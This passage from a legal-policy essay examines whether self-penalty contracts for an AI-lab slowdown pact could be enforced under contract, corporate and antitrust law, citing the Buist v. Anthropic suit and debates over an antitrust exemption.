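Conditional share terms have a better chance of being enforced. The contract could give a lab's founders some of their shares only if the lab kept to the speed limit, instead of fining the lab for a breach. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an agreement under which former partners lost deferred payments if they went to work for a competitor. The court treated staying away from competitors as a condition for receiving the money, so it did not apply the usual test for damages. The English court in *Cavendish* similarly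 distinguished the price paid for performing a contract from the consequence of breaking it.

Courts consider a term's effect as well as its wording, and the *Restatement* warns against disguised penalties. A term that gave founders extra shares for pacing would be legally safer than one that took away shares they already owned. The extra shares would have to be worth more than the gain from racing, so the existing shareholders would pay a lot for the founders' cooperation.

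### The duties of directors

A lab's directors have to act in its interests, and a shareholder could sue them for promising to throw away billions. Courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. Signing would also be hard to call a waste of money, because the lab receives its rivals' promises in return, and in the example each lab expects to get 10 instead of 5. Directors who signed a self-penalty with nothing in return would be in a weaker position.

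OpenAI and Anthropic have an additional defence, since both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The directors of an ordinary company, such as Google's parent, would have to rely more on arguing that pacing is good for shareholders.

These duties may cause more trouble after a breach. The directors of the lab that paced might feel obliged to accept money to waive the penalty, and those of the lab that raced might feel obliged to challenge it in court. In a 1994 takeover case, *Paramount v. QVC*, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires a board to act in a way that limits its duties to shareholders. An irrevocable escrow avoids much of this conflict because it leaves the board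 with no decision to make after the breach.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Directors also may not knowingly break the law, which is a serious problem if the agreement violates antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can make them legal. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls a coordinated pause a hard case. It may be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, one of the classic restraints the Act was meant to prevent.

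Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a lab that slows down on its own. Felstead applies this distinction to OpenAI's charter. A promise to stop competing with a careful rival might count as OpenAI's own decision, but a promise to start assisting that rival presumably needs the rival's consent. Similarly, a lab could probably sign a self-penalty with a charity without consulting its competitors. But if the penalty takes effect only when the other labs sign too, it is part of an agreement among rivals. The unanimity clause that protects a lab from having to slow down alone also exposes that lab to antitrust law.

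A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The labs' case for pacing is uncomfortably similar. They might do better to argue that customers want safer models and that no lab can afford to supply them alone, because competition is supposed to deliver what customers want.

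Government involvement would not make a private agreement legal either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that federal officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The White House Accord has the president's support, but it does not give the six companies legal permission to agree on a speed limit.

If a court found the agreement illegal, it would not enforce the penalty, so a lab that wanted to escape a penalty would have a strong reason to argue that its own contract was unlawful. Customers could also sue over an illegal agreement for three times their losses, and the government could bring criminal charges in the most serious cases.

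### The lawsuit over the September announcements

Customers have already sued over the labs' statements about slowing down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order requiring the companies to stop. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) describes the alleged harm as a loss in the value of paid subscriptions.

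The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They also cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Stan reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

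The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or for an exemption.

Public enthusiasm for slowing down is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly since none of the leaders named a speed. A contract with self-penalties would give the plaintiffs a signed document with a speed limit and a schedule of penalties, so they would no longer have to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts.

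### The request for an exemption

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to solve the problem earlier in the year by securing a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time of the *Buist* complaint.

A self-penalty would need a broader exemption than the waiver Amodei requested for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune quotes him. Permission to talk would not necessarily include permission to sign a contract that limits development and punishes anyone who exceeds the limit. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is closer to what a self-penalty would need.

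The administration's response has been hostile. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let the existing companies work together. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, but he has since become a vice chair of the government's AI task force. "Moat-digging" in the Law360 headline is the same accusation, since investors use "moat" for whatever protects a company from competitors.

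Critics outside the government agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and favour a different structure for safety talks. The law professor Zephyr Teachout complains more broadly, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws, all of which would leave them less bound by existing law.

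The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that wanted less competition would make the same request as one that feared a catastrophe. Slower development could save the labs billions in computing costs while their customers kept paying the same prices. But the request may still be justified, and Congress could test it by offering an exemption with conditions a cartel would dislike. For instance, the labs might have to spend their savings on published safety research, let outsiders read the contract, keep competing on price and let new companies enter the market.

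Most of the antitrust specialists consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all. This specialist still preferred guidance to a statute, because guidance is easier to withdraw if it becomes outdated.

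In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead notes that Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from that decision, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published guidance on a slowdown.

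A favourable letter would state only what the Justice Department intends to do, so customers like the *Buist* plaintiffs could still sue. A court would also have to decide for itself whether the contract was legal before enforcing a penalty. The labs would probably need a statute for a self-penalty worth billions.

### How a self-penalty resembles a cartel's

A cartel also needs a way to punish members that cheat. The International Steel Cartel, which European producers formed in 1926, fined members $4 a ton for exceeding their quotas. German producers kept exceeding theirs and within a few years negotiated lower fines. A self-penalty with independent auditors and irrevocable escrow would be a much more effective form of this penalty.

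Better enforcement increases whatever benefit or harm an agreement brings the public, so a judge who saw the pact as a restriction of output would count the self-penalty against the labs. The penalty might prove that the labs meant to keep their promise, but that would not distinguish them from the members of a price-fixing cartel. The labs' position would be somewhat stronger because no money passes between competitors and the contract does not restrict prices.

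The labs could reduce their antitrust risk by penalizing something other than speed. They already cooperate in limited ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement for sharing safety information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A contract in which each lab agreed to publish accurate computing records, and to forfeit money if it falsified them, would not restrict how much anyone develops. It would not slow the race directly, but in a stag hunt, where labs race mainly because they distrust one another, reliable information about rivals might be enough to slow them down.

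To allow a real speed limit, Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already gives joint research projects some protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception for restrictions that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.

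Such a law could also require courts to enforce the labs' self-penalties, overriding the rule against penalty clauses. But a Congress willing to go that far could instead set a speed limit itself and fine any lab that broke it, including labs that had refused to sign.
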